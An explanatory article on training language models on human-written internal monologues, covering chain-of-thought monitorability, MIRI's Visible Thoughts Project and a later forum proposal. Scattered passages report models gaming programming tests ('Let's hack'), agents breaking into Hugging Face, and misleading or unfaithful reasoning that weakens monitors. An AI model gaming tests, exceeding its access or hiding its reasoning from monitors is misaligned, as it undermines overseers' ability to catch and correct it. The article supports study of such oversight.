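# Training language models on human-written internal monologues to make their reasoning readable

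## Reading a language model's reasoning

Training on human-written internal monologues is a proposed way to make a language model's reasoning readable. People write down their thoughts as they compose or predict a text, and developers train a model to produce similar thoughts before its output. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, launched the Visible Thoughts Project for this purpose in 2021. Judging whether such a method could work requires knowing how language models learn, why they write out reasoning, and what a reader can conclude from it.

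### How a language model learns

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To write a passage, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

Developers first train the model on a very large body of existing text. At each position the model assigns some probability to the token that actually follows, and the training procedure computes a penalty from it, the log loss:

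loss = −log p(actual next token | preceding text)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 for the actual token gives a loss of about 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives zero. The procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its calculations, in small steps that lower the average loss. The average is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token actually follows such text, so overconfidence raises it. Log loss depends only on these probabilities, so two models that calculate in entirely different ways receive the same loss if their probabilities agree, even if a person could follow the workings of only one of them.

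Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to a smaller set of examples that developers have selected or commissioned. The model then tends to imitate these examples, whether they are polite replies to customers or worked solutions.

Reinforcement learning needs no example text. The model generates many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. For a mathematics problem, the reward can be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Developers use rewards of this kind to produce reasoning models, which write long passages of working before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that when only the result is rewarded, training shapes the working only to help reach that result. Gibberish therefore gets the same reward as clear English if it leads to the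 right answer.

### Generated text as working memory

A chain of thought is any intermediate reasoning text that a language model generates before its answer. The term comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The paper is now mainly of historical interest, since developers train their strongest models to reason in text by default. Wei and colleagues instead put a few solved problems into the prompt, eight for most of their arithmetic tests, with the steps of each solution written out. In one of their illustrations, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included steps it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. Prompted with worked steps, Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion weights, set a new record on GSM8K, a collection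 of mathematical word problems. Only models with roughly 100 billion weights or more benefited. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than they had with answer-only examples.

Hobbyists had found the trick earlier. The essay *NN Inner Monologue* dates it to July 2020, when early users of GPT-3 led the model through arithmetic by writing a dialogue with a fictional character. Another essay, *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning*, places it on the message board 4chan late that year. *NN Inner Monologue* offers a simple model of why it works. If a problem has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, the whole succeeds with probability pⁿ. Over five steps, raising p from 90% to 99% raises the success rate from about 59% to 95%, so making single steps easier greatly improves the chance of solving the whole problem.

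A model can do only a limited amount of computation per token. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks that pass text upwards through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use results from the layers below it, but not from those above it in the same pass. If the model writes a result down as a token, that token enters at the bottom of the next pass and every layer can use it, much as a person multiplying two long numbers uses scratch paper. Korbak and colleagues conclude that in a transformer any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must at some point go through the chain of thought.

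According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), the number of layers limits how many sequential steps a model can carry out if it answers at once, but a model that first writes T intermediate tokens can carry out about T steps. Standard transformers provably cannot solve some problems with an immediate answer, such as checking whether a path connects two points in a network. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that intermediate text can extend what a transformer can compute, by an amount that depends on the length of the text. These theoretical results concern what is possible and do not establish that any particular model uses its text this way. Some direct evidence comes from *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), in which a small model stored intermediate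 values in its written tokens much as a program stores them in variables, though only on two artificial tasks.

Extra text can also help a model regardless of what the text says, because each additional token allows more computation inside the network. Wei and colleagues had a model write a row of dots in place of its reasoning and saw no real improvement over an immediate answer. However, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that filler tokens work as well as a true chain of thought on certain tasks. A model that does better when it writes more is therefore not necessarily using what it writes.

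The amount of computation per token can also change. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …* (Kahn, 2026) reports that part of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, sends its data through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. The model can then do more of its reasoning without text. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that do not depend on architecture. Whatever the cause, OpenAI acknowledges a substantial decrease in how useful the model's chain of thought is for monitoring, according to documentation quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

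### Why people want to read it

An AI agent that runs commands on a computer can do damage in seconds, and a developer who checks only the log of its actions may not discover the damage until afterwards. Because the chain of thought comes before the action, Korbak and colleagues describe an automated monitor that reads it and flags suspicious passages, so that the developer can block the action, substitute a safer one or examine the case more closely. They expect the monitor to find such passages because a model has to write out part of its reasoning to succeed at hard tasks, and often does so on easier ones too. Models caught exploiting flaws in their tests have written phrases such as "Let's hack". *On Thinkish* cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) on a model that cheated at programming tasks. Monitoring the code alone caught about 60% of the model's most widespread tricks,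 and monitoring the code together with the chain of thought caught 95%.

The same text helps people find honest mistakes, since a reader can look for the line where a calculation went wrong. It also helps them reconstruct events. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gizmodo quotes one of the outside investigators as saying that a lack of reasoning transcripts "would have greatly undermined our investigation".

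Giving a monitor more text can also make supervision worse. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports on a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model checked the records of another. The checking model missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. This suggests that a plausible justification can mislead a monitor, but the size of the effect is uncertain because OpenAI did not disclose the number of records or explain the result.

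The main alternative to reading a model's reasoning is to analyse the network's internals. As a model runs, each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers try to work out which patterns in them correspond to which concepts. They often use probes, which are small classifiers that each detect a given pattern. Activations have a clear advantage over text because they are the computation itself, while a chain of thought is one of its products and may misrepresent it. But people can't read activations directly, and Korbak and colleagues believe that reliable tools for overseeing models this way will require further research breakthroughs. Developers can combine the two approaches. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes an OpenAI system in which probes scan the activations and separate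 reviewer models then examine the written reasoning and tool use.

### Legible, load-bearing and faithful

People who call a model's reasoning "readable" may have any of three properties in mind, and a text can have one without the others.

Reasoning text is **legible** if a human reader can follow it. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, grade legibility from 0 to 4, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. A confused text full of wrong turns can receive full marks, as can one that doesn't help explain the final answer. They used another language model to grade five reasoning models on hard problems, and the models averaged between 97% and 100% of the maximum.

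Reasoning text is **load-bearing** if changing its content changes the output. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes by which information can travel from the prompt P to the answer A: through the chain of thought C, or directly. To test whether the answer depends on C, a researcher keeps the prompt, replaces C with an altered text C′, and checks whether p(A | P, C) differs from p(A | P, C′). Reading the text is not enough to tell whether it is load-bearing. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) compare two sentences from one solution to a geometry problem, both of which begin with the thought that there may be an error somewhere. One had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer, and the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

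Reasoning text is **faithful** if it truly reports the considerations that produced the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, also require the text to influence the answer, disclose every critical cause and follow sound standards of reasoning. They concede that the last condition is not strict, because a true report of a model's bad reasoning would describe bad reasoning. Leaving influence out of the definition is useful because whether a model uses its text is a separate question from whether the text is true, and the two require different experiments.

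A problem from Barez and colleagues illustrates the differences. It asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm. Suppose that a model writes out this calculation and answers 30. A researcher then changes the 13 in the text to 16 and lets the model continue, and the answer is still 30, perhaps because this triangle is so common in textbooks that the model can produce its perimeter directly. The text is legible but not load-bearing. It is also unfaithful, since it describes a calculation that did not produce the answer.

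Now suppose the model writes a string of unrelated words and symbols and again answers 30, but the answer becomes wrong if someone alters the string. This text is load-bearing and illegible, and nobody can judge whether it is faithful until they decode it. *On Thinkish* reproduces a real example of similar-looking text, part of a chain of thought from OpenAI's o3 that contains the words "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions".

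Finally, suppose someone has planted a false line in the prompt, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model works out the third side in clear English, copies the total from the planted line without mentioning it, and answers 32. If a researcher changes the 13 in the model's text to 14, the planted line no longer fits, so the model adds the numbers itself and answers 31. The text is legible and the answer depends on it, but the text is not faithful because it omits the source of the total. A reader who saw only the text would think the model had added carelessly.

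Omissions of this last kind also occur in real models' reasoning. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, studied medical diagnoses that a model had less than a 1% chance of giving without a chain of thought. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses, but this influence almost never appeared in the written reasoning.

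Existing text contains few examples of thinking for a model to imitate, because people seldom publish the working behind what they write. Rewarding a model for correct answers does not require its reasoning to be readable either. If people write out reasoning for a model to train on, it may learn to reason in language that others can follow. Its reasoning would then be readable from the start, but it is much less certain whether the model would rely on that text to reach its answers, or whether the text would accurately reflect how it reached them.

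## The Visible Thoughts Project, 2021 to 2024

In November 2021, MIRI offered $1.2 million for a dataset of interactive stories in which writers recorded their thoughts before each passage. It hypothesized that training language models to produce such "visible thoughts" would make the models easier to understand. MIRI thought the training might also make them more capable, though this was not the goal. The thoughts would be visible to the people operating the system, but not to its users. They had to come before each passage because MIRI wanted them to help construct it rather than explain it afterwards.

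### Why MIRI chose text adventures

In a role-playing game such as Dungeons & Dragons, a dungeon master describes a scene, a player says what their character does, and the dungeon master describes the result. By 2021, the online game AI Dungeon was using a language model as its dungeon master. MIRI borrowed the game's format and called one complete story a run.

MIRI gave two reasons for choosing this task. Language models were already good at writing English paragraphs, and the task seemed unusually open to introspection. People cannot explain how they recognise a face, but MIRI expected that an introspective author could write down how and why they would continue a story.

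Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, also gave a commercial reason for the project when he answered questions about it. Players wanted stories that stayed coherent over many hours, and the systems of 2021 couldn't provide them. He argued that if written thoughts helped a model keep track of its plot, developers would adopt the method for their own benefit, and the models would become more readable as a side effect. He worried that research on the internals of neural networks didn't offer developers a similarly quick benefit.

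Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, also thought the method might improve models, which he saw as a reason for caution. MIRI's policy was to try such projects privately first, to avoid helping others build more powerful systems. It tried this one privately in mid-2021, but the work went too slowly. MIRI decided to continue in public because other groups were publishing similar ideas and the likely gains in capability seemed modest.

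### One step of a story

The sample MIRI published with its announcement is set in a magical academy under attack by zombies. The thoughts refer to the player's character as Prota, short for protagonist. In the opening step, Prota and a roommate named Lior hear a shout as they reach the dining hall, and the player asks what it was.

The next step begins with the dungeon master's thoughts. The shout came from Morven, a first-year student who has just discovered a zombie and will attack it with fire. Lior can recognise Morven's voice and knows that Morven is a Fire mage, but he doesn't know about the zombie, so he will worry that Morven is about to set something alight. The prompt, which in this project means the passage the player reads, comes next. In it, Lior remarks that the shout sounded like Morven and hopes the academy isn't about to catch fire. The player's action is to ask whether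 they should go and look or whether that is too dangerous. The dungeon master notes that Prota is talking to Lior, then writes the outcome, which restates the player's words as part of the story.

A reader can trace Lior's remark to the thoughts before it. He mentions fire because he knows what Morven can do. He doesn't know there is a zombie, so he doesn't mention one.

MIRI asked authors to mark different kinds of thought with punctuation. The last example below is based on MIRI's description because the published steps contain no thoughts in braces.

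| Mark | Kind of thought | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Reasoning about the fictional world | Lior has already met the other students, so he will know who is shouting |
| (Parentheses) | Reasoning about the plot or the player | The shout should introduce the premise of the story |
| [Square brackets] | Facts to remember for later | Morven is an aggressive Fire mage |
| {Braces}, optional | Reflection on the dungeon master's own thinking | The story has no obvious way forward, so go back and rethink it |

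Authors could combine the marks. For example, a note that the quest is of medium length has both parentheses and square brackets, because the fact is lasting and is about the story rather than the academy.

In a later guide for authors, MIRI used a Sherlock Holmes example to explain the difference between thoughts in plain text and thoughts in parentheses. If asked why the detectives met a thief in an alley, Dr Watson would say that the thief was on his way back from the pub, while Arthur Conan Doyle would say that his characters were stuck and needed a clue. MIRI called these Watsonian and Doylist reasoning, and it wanted both. With Watsonian thoughts alone, a reader could see why an event made sense in the fictional world, but not why the author chose it over other equally plausible events.

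The guide also shows what authors could leave out of the thoughts. In one example, the thoughts before the prompt settle on a magical creature, and only the prompt makes it a centaur. The author then adds a note that the forest contains centaurs, so that later scenes don't contradict this one. MIRI allowed such additions and told authors that they needn't justify every detail. A model that imitated the format perfectly would therefore still make some choices that its earlier thoughts didn't explain. When the forum user sd marlow tried writing in the format, he had similar trouble, because some details the story needed occurred to him only as he wrote the prompt.

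### The planned data and training

MIRI planned to collect 10 runs and then about 100 more, each with around 1,000 steps. An average step would contain about 250 words of thoughts and a prompt of about 50 words, followed by a player's action of 2 to 20 words. This comes to roughly 300,000 words per run and 30 million words for 100 runs, most of them thoughts.

MIRI guessed that a skilled author would need two months for each run and that the whole dataset would take 20 author-years. Writing 300,000 words in two months means about 7,000 words every working day, a pace few novelists could sustain. But MIRI asked only for a world that responded coherently to the characters, not for the quality of a published novel. It was unsure how much skill the work would take, but expected that authors would need to be fairly introspective about their writing and willing to change their approach after feedback.

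With the data in hand, MIRI intended to retrain a large existing model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 or Google's T5, in two modes. Let h be the recent history of the run, including earlier thoughts, t the next thought and s the next prompt. Each mode would minimise the log loss on its own part of the text:

loss of the first mode = −log p(t | h)

loss of the second mode = −log p(s | h, t)

One model, the monologue model, learns to produce a person's thoughts from the preceding text. A second, the output model, learns to produce the next passage from the preceding text and the thoughts. During a game, the monologue model would write a thought, the output model would use it to write the prompt, and the player would respond. The program would then add all three to the history and begin the next step.

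These losses reward the monologue model for assigning high probability to what a human dungeon master would think at that point in the story, not for describing what the network itself computes. The output model receives the history as well as the thought, and several commenters objected that the thoughts and the story might come from unrelated mechanisms.

Memory was a more immediate problem, because leading models of 2021 could read only about 2,048 tokens at a time. That is roughly 1,500 words, or about five steps in MIRI's format. By step 500, a model could no longer see a character's name from step 20. Yudkowsky designed the format with this limit in mind. He had authors write long-term notes to themselves in square brackets, in the hope that a model could learn to do the same. But MIRI's announcement did not explain how a program would put an old note back into the text the model could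 see.

MIRI guessed that the method needed a model at least about as good as GPT-3. It thought it plausible that even GPT-3 could not use the data, in which case it hoped that GPT-4 or a later system could.

### Tests of success and Soares's doubts

MIRI hoped the resulting stories would be more coherent, but its main tests were whether someone without training could read the thoughts and accurately predict how the story would develop over the next few passages, and sometimes explain why an event had happened. In the sample, someone reading the thoughts learns about the zombie before any character mentions it.

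MIRI also wanted people to be able to control the story by editing the thoughts. Suppose an operator replaced the note that Morven is a Fire mage with one that Morven controls water. Lior should then worry about a flood. If he still worried about fire, the output model would not be using the edited thought, perhaps because an earlier passage had already mentioned Morven's powers. If he began to talk about something unrelated, the thought would be affecting the story, but not through its meaning.

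Passing the prediction test would show that the thoughts were legible and informative, but not that the model relied on them, because both modes receive the same history and could produce compatible texts independently. The editing test checks for that reliance directly. A model could pass both tests and still leave some of the reasons for its choices out of its thoughts, so passing both wouldn't establish that the thoughts were faithful.

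Many proposals for making AI safe assume that people will be able to read an AI's thoughts, for instance to catch early signs of deception. Soares wrote that he didn't expect such plans to work, "for a variety of reasons", which he did not list. He and Yudkowsky still wanted evidence from the project on whether a modern AI system could be made to do its thinking in steps that people can read. Soares also warned that the researchers who had proposed such plans did not necessarily consider this experiment a good test of them.

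Soares distinguished the project from Circuits, a line of research led by Chris Olah that examines the parts of a neural network directly to find out what they compute. Visible thoughts were a less ambitious approach, in which the network would remain a black box that produced readable text on the way to its output. The method did not constrain how the network produced that text. MIRI did not claim that its approach was better, and had long said that Circuits research deserved as much money as it could productively use.

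His description seems to conflict with MIRI's stated goal of gaining "some qualitative access to the system's internals", but the two are consistent if "the system" means both modes together, with the thoughts as the text that passes from one to the other. People could then read an internal part of the system without understanding the network that wrote it. How much they would learn depends on how much of the story's composition passes through that text.

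### Suggestions from commenters

MIRI posted the announcement on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and invited suggestions. Many replies concerned the length of the runs. A commenter who trained large language models pointed out that each run would fill about 600 pages, far more than any model of the time could read at once. In this commenter's experience, 100 short sequences trained a model better than 10 long ones with the same total word count. Shorter runs would also be easier to commission, since more people can write 60 pages than 600, and an author who gave up halfway would waste less work. The commenter also would have preferred a more general task than fantasy games, and thought that an effort costing over a million dollars and lasting several years was a poorly designed pilot.

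Yudkowsky answered that long stories are easier to write per step. An author with 1,000 steps can choose a premise and make up the rest along the way, while an author with 100 steps must bring the plot to an interesting point quickly, without knowing what the player will do. He also wanted data suited to future systems that could read a whole book, because he considered them more dangerous than those that could read only a page. But he said he would be delighted to receive good short runs and pay for them in proportion, and he suggested, without committing MIRI, $2,000 each for the first 50 runs of 100 steps. MIRI later relaxed its requirement somewhat, asking in its guide for runs of "a few hundred to a thousand" steps.

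Another commenter recommended starting with something much cheaper and described an experiment their team had tried. The team had inserted information such as book titles and web addresses, between special markers, at random points in a model's training text. They could then have the model estimate, at any point in a text, how likely it was to come from a newspaper or a message board. The labels matched the text more closely in larger models and helped to filter out irrelevant material, but the results were not impressive enough for the team to continue. Such labels cost almost nothing and exist for a huge variety of texts, but they record where a text came from and contain very little of what its author was thinking.

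The same commenter suggested paying people to annotate existing books, which would save the cost of writing new stories. But someone who had tried adding thoughts to finished text reported that it was much harder than writing the thoughts and the passage together. Writing the thoughts was most of the work anyway, so starting with a finished passage saved little. Another worry, which other commenters raised even about new stories, was that authors would supply rationalisations instead of the thoughts that had guided them. Yudkowsky and his co-author had taken turns writing the sample, so whoever wrote a thought never wrote the prompt that followed. They could therefore see at once when a thought left out something the prompt needed.

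Someone else asked what MIRI could learn from annotated stories that it couldn't learn from computer code, since models had already trained on a great deal of code with programmers' comments. These comments often state what a piece of code is for, but they seldom record the alternatives the programmer rejected, and many describe finished code, so they are a weak substitute for the thoughts MIRI wanted. Others proposed transcripts of people talking while they play video games, or chess games annotated by the players. Another suggestion was to replace human authors with mathematics software that prints each step of a solution. Such explanations would cost little and would match the procedure they describe, but they would cover only problems for which someone has already written a procedure.

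A few commenters doubted that the format suited the way people think. Dungeon masters plan much of a story in advance, handle many turns almost automatically and think hard about a few critical ones, whereas MIRI's plan called for thoughts at nearly every step. One person who tried the format found that choosing the right brackets interrupted the writing and was itself a thought that the format did not record. This commenter suggested dropping the brackets and collecting more text, unless researchers would later need them to edit one kind of thought at a time. Another proposed that authors record themselves thinking aloud, which would give a fuller transcript that MIRI could condense afterwards.

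One commenter on the proposal for cheap labels disagreed that MIRI should look for savings. They argued that learning to collect rich data from people at scale was probably the most valuable part of the project, whether or not this task proved useful. MIRI was also interested in that skill.

### Payments and closure

MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first 10 runs that met its standard, and a further $1 million to anyone who could show they were able to produce 100. Yudkowsky or people he chose would judge the quality. MIRI was willing to pay promising applicants' expenses in advance and deduct them from any prize. Soares believed that a shortage of people who could lead projects without constant supervision was holding MIRI back, and he hoped the prize would also attract someone MIRI could later hire.

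Commenters compared the offer to a lottery for individual authors, who might write 600 pages and then find that MIRI disliked the work or that others had already won the 10 prizes. MIRI reduced this risk in a December 2021 FAQ by offering $20 a step for partial runs of sufficient quality, and said it would pay this for at least the first 5,000 steps it received.

MIRI announced the first accepted partial run in January 2022. A team led by the LessWrong user Vanilla_cabs had written 266 steps and earned $5,320. MIRI published the text as an example for other authors, and the team kept extending it. Two months into the project, MIRI had accepted less than 3% of the 10,000 steps planned for the first 10 runs.

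MIRI later recruited authors one at a time. *Open Thread 262* on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten advertised $100 for good first attempts and the possibility of further work. According to the guide for authors, MIRI paid the $100 for a sample of 6 to 8 steps with a short outline of the story. If MIRI liked the sample, it gave the applicant more detailed feedback and paid $50 for another 5 steps. Those who passed this stage could sign a continuing contract. MIRI kept the right to alter and reuse the runs without naming their authors.

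On March 14, 2023, MIRI withdrew the $20,000 prizes and set the rate for new runs at $10 a step. Authors whose runs it had approved for full production before January 2023 kept their earlier rate. The new rate was half what MIRI had paid for the first runs, though it matched the original offer of $1 million for 100 runs of 1,000 steps. MIRI stopped recruiting authors on October 12, 2023, and marked the project closed on May 31, 2024.

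In its newsletter that month, MIRI (2024) said it had hoped to build a new kind of dataset and to find someone who could create an organisation to produce it. "Neither hope played out", it wrote, and machine learning had moved on, so a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 was not necessarily still useful more than two years later. MIRI had regarded the idea as a long shot from the start, although a relatively promising one.

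MIRI did not specify which developments had made the data less useful, but a likely candidate is chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues published in January 2022, two months after the project was announced. The method did not replace what MIRI wanted, because the steps of an arithmetic problem are much simpler than an author's reasons for introducing a zombie into a story, but it gave researchers readable intermediate text to study without waiting for 30 million words of new data.

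In the newsletter, MIRI thanked the many writers and support staff who had contributed over two and a half years, but did not report how many runs they completed. It also did not mention a released dataset or a model trained on the runs. A search found no sign of either, and did not find the text of the FAQ. The public record of the stories consists mainly of MIRI's own sample and the partial run from January 2022. Without a trained model, nobody could carry out the prediction or editing tests. The project therefore provides evidence about how hard it is to organise the writing of such data, but not about whether a model trained on the data would use the thoughts it produced.

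## The proposal to record how people predict the next word

Less than four months after MIRI closed the Visible Thoughts Project, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs*, published on September 12, 2024, reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and would have placed among the top 500 students in the United States in a qualifier for the national mathematics olympiad. OpenAI attributed o1's ability to reinforcement learning. The model, which OpenAI has since deprecated, prompted a second proposal for training on human monologues.

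OpenAI published some samples of o1's reasoning with the announcement. RobertM, a software engineer at Lightcone Infrastructure who helps run LessWrong, found them much terser than usual chatbot prose and sometimes incomprehensible. RobertM thought this was what one would expect if OpenAI had rewarded good final answers without showing the reasoning to the people who rated them, but forum members couldn't tell from OpenAI's documents exactly what it had rewarded. Another participant, who had followed every step of o1's work on a cipher and a polynomial, called the reasoning inefficient rather than incomprehensible.

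Forum members suggested several remedies. One was to show raters only part of the reasoning, sometimes without the answer, and ask whether it seemed on the right track. The user Ebenezer Dukakis suggested penalising text that reads unnaturally, but preferred having a model learn to reason by imitating people. The comment appears undated in *All of Ebenezer Dukakis's Comments + Replies* on LessWrong.

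### From human guesses to a joined system

The proposal starts with a large collection of existing text. Writers read a text up to some point, try to predict the next word, and write down their internal monologue as they do so. Developers then train a monologue model to predict the writer's monologue from the text so far, and a separate output model to predict the actual next word from both the text and the monologue. The two models work together only in production, when the output model receives monologues from the monologue model instead of from people.

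Dukakis sketched this in a few sentences and left many details open. The writers presumably must not see the next word, because they could put it straight into the monologue, and the monologue model would then have to learn to imitate knowledge it doesn't have. People also guess whole words while models predict tokens, so if a long name takes up four tokens, a developer would have to decide whether one monologue covers all four or the system writes a new one in the middle of the name.

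The comment describes the monologue as a sort of "working memory" with an incentive to be human-like and interpretable. But in the proposal as written, the output model receives only the monologue for the current word and the earlier words of the corpus. If a writer works out on page 2 who the murderer is, the output model won't have that conclusion on page 3 unless the new monologue repeats it.

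### What the joined system computes

Let x be the text so far, m a monologue and y the next word. The monologue model gives each possible monologue a probability p₁(m | x), and the output model gives each possible next word a probability p₂(y | x, m). Together they give the next word the probability

p(y | x) = Σₘ p₁(m | x) · p₂(y | x, m)

The sum is over all possible monologues. Each term is the probability that the output model assigns to y given a monologue, multiplied by the probability that the monologue model generates that monologue.

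An invented example shows how this could improve a prediction. The text so far is "Anna had 17 marbles, gave away 9 and found 5, so she has ...", and the next word is 13. If a model without a monologue gives 13 a probability of 0.40, its loss is −log₂ 0.40 = 1.32 bits.

Now add a monologue. In 90% of cases the monologue model writes that 17 − 9 = 8 and 8 + 5 = 13, and the output model then gives 13 a probability of 0.95. In the other 10% it makes a slip, writes that 17 − 9 = 7 and ends in 12, and the output model then gives 13 a probability of only 0.02. The joined system therefore gives 13 a probability of

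0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.857

and its loss is −log₂ 0.857 = 0.22 bits. The monologues don't have to be this accurate to help. With the same output model, the joined system does better than 0.40 as long as more than about 41% of the monologues are right. Below that, the model would do better without them.

No program could compute the full sum for real monologues, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of only 20 tokens. A program would instead draw one monologue from the monologue model and give it to the output model. Over many draws, the program would still choose 13 in 85.7% of cases, but the loss on each prediction would depend heavily on the monologue drawn. The loss is 0.07 bits after a correct monologue and 5.64 bits after one with the slip, which averages 0.63 bits. This is less than half the loss without a monologue, but nearly three times the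 0.22 bits from the full sum.

Sampling five monologues and averaging the output model's probabilities would lower the average loss to about 0.24 bits, but the system would have to write five times as much text. Anyone who wanted to know where the word came from would also have to read five monologues, one or two of which might contradict the others. With a single monologue, a person who sees the system answer 12 can trace the mistake to the line where 17 − 9 became 7.

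### Seeing the thought behind a word

Dukakis imagined an interface in which a person could point the mouse at a word and read the monologue that led to it. Pointing at the 13 in the marble problem would show the subtraction and the addition. Dukakis added that, realistically, the system would do this only for the trickier words, not for obvious ones such as "has" after "so she".

The comment doesn't explain how a program would pick those words. The program could request a monologue whenever the output model, predicting without one, spreads its probability over many possible words. This would catch the marble problem but might miss words that matter for other reasons. For example, in a sentence about whether a medicine is safe for children, the model might be almost certain that the next word is "not", but a reader would still want to know why.

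Predicting a text also differs from writing one. The writers in this proposal guess what somebody else wrote, so their monologues will contain thoughts such as "this sounds like a newspaper, so the surname probably comes next" or "the author has just praised the film twice, so a 'but' is coming". When the joined system writes its own text, it uses such guesses to choose its words. A person who moves the mouse over "but" would learn that an author would probably turn to criticism here, and might not learn what the criticism is based on.

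Dukakis also hoped that the method could replace reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. Developers have used it to turn base models, which have only learned to predict text, into chatbots. Dukakis suggested that if monologues made a base model powerful enough, developers could instead fine-tune it on conversations in which people with PhDs play a helpful, honest and harmless chatbot.

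This fits the rest of the design, which relies on imitation instead of rewards. But the comment doesn't say whether the people playing the chatbot would write monologues too. If they didn't, the monologue model would have learned only from people guessing the next word of a corpus, yet it would have to write the thoughts of a chatbot deciding what to say. The hope is also much more modest than what OpenAI had just achieved with o1. Fine-tuning on expert conversations shows a model how experts answer, while reinforcement learning lets it find methods that aren't in its examples.

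### How the design differs from MIRI's

The two proposals differ mainly in what the writers do.

A writer for MIRI composed about 250 words of thoughts for a passage of about 50 words, or five words of thought per word of the passage. A writer for Dukakis would compose a whole monologue for one word. If these monologues averaged 50 words, a length chosen only for illustration, the ratio would be ten times higher. MIRI's full plan of 100 runs came to about 25 million words of thoughts. At that length, the same amount of writing would cover 500,000 predictions, or one for each word in about five novels.

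Dukakis asked only for a large corpus and gave no figure for its size. The predictions wouldn't have to come from consecutive words. Half a million monologues could cover one difficult word in each of half a million documents, including news reports, proofs, court judgments and computer code. One commenter on MIRI's plan had wanted a more general task than fantasy games, and this would be one. Writers also wouldn't have to invent a story and keep it consistent for 1,000 steps, so a writer who gave up after an afternoon would still leave usable data. But a model trained on isolated predictions would see few examples of how a person follows a plan over many pages. MIRI's long runs were meant to provide those examples, and MIRI kept earlier thoughts in the history that its model would read.

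The thoughts would also differ in kind. In its guide for authors, MIRI asked for the questions a dungeon master considers, the constraints on the story and the possibilities that come up in brainstorming. These thoughts help to determine the passage, so an author who decides that the shout came from Morven can't be mistaken about it. A person who predicts the next word of an existing text can be wrong, because their thoughts have no effect on what the text says.

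A developer can check every guess against the actual next word in the corpus, whereas MIRI had no correct answers to check against. The developer could use the results to find which writers' monologues lead to good predictions, or which kinds of text monologues help with most.

But it also limits what a monologue can contribute. MIRI's authors knew things about the next passage that nobody could work out from the story so far, such as their decision to bring in a magical creature, so even a perfect predictor would benefit from reading their thoughts. A writer who guesses the next word of a corpus has seen only the same text as the model, so the monologue adds no evidence about which word comes next. It can help only by spelling out an inference the output model would otherwise miss, or by supplying general knowledge the model lacks. In the marble problem, 17, 9 and 5 already determine the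 answer, and the monologue helps because the model can't reliably do the sum in one step. A stronger model that immediately gave 13 a probability of 0.99 would not need it.

### Why the two models train separately

A participant in the forum thread *rats s shortform* explained that when developers who use reinforcement learning say they don't optimise the chain of thought, they mean they don't train it to look nice. They still train it to contribute as much as possible to the answer.

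Dukakis's monologue model would receive neither kind of training. Its loss is −log p₁(m | x), where m is what the writer wrote, and the actual next word, y, doesn't appear in it. Training would therefore favor a monologue that led to a better prediction only if a person was likely to write it. The output model's loss is −log p₂(y | x, m), with the same m, so it learns to use the writer's monologues but can't change them.

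If the joined system were trained on its predictions, the two models could adjust to each other until they developed a code that no reader understands. Suppose, as another invented case, that the string "mar 8 vv 13 13" led the output model to give 13 a probability of 0.99, compared with 0.95 after the sum in plain English. The loss would fall from 0.07 to about 0.01 bits, so training would make the string more probable. With separate training, the monologue model gives the string almost no probability because no writer has produced anything like it.

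MIRI's two losses have the same form and give the same protection. However, MIRI intended to train two modes of one model, so training on stories and training on thoughts would have adjusted the same weights. Training on stories could then have affected how the model wrote its thoughts, but only as a side effect, because people would still have written the thoughts it read during training. Using two separate models would prevent this side effect.

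Separate training also has drawbacks. If writers make a certain mistake in 10% of their sums, the monologue model with the lowest loss makes it in 10% of its sums too. Training on correct answers would gradually remove such errors, but the proposal excludes it.

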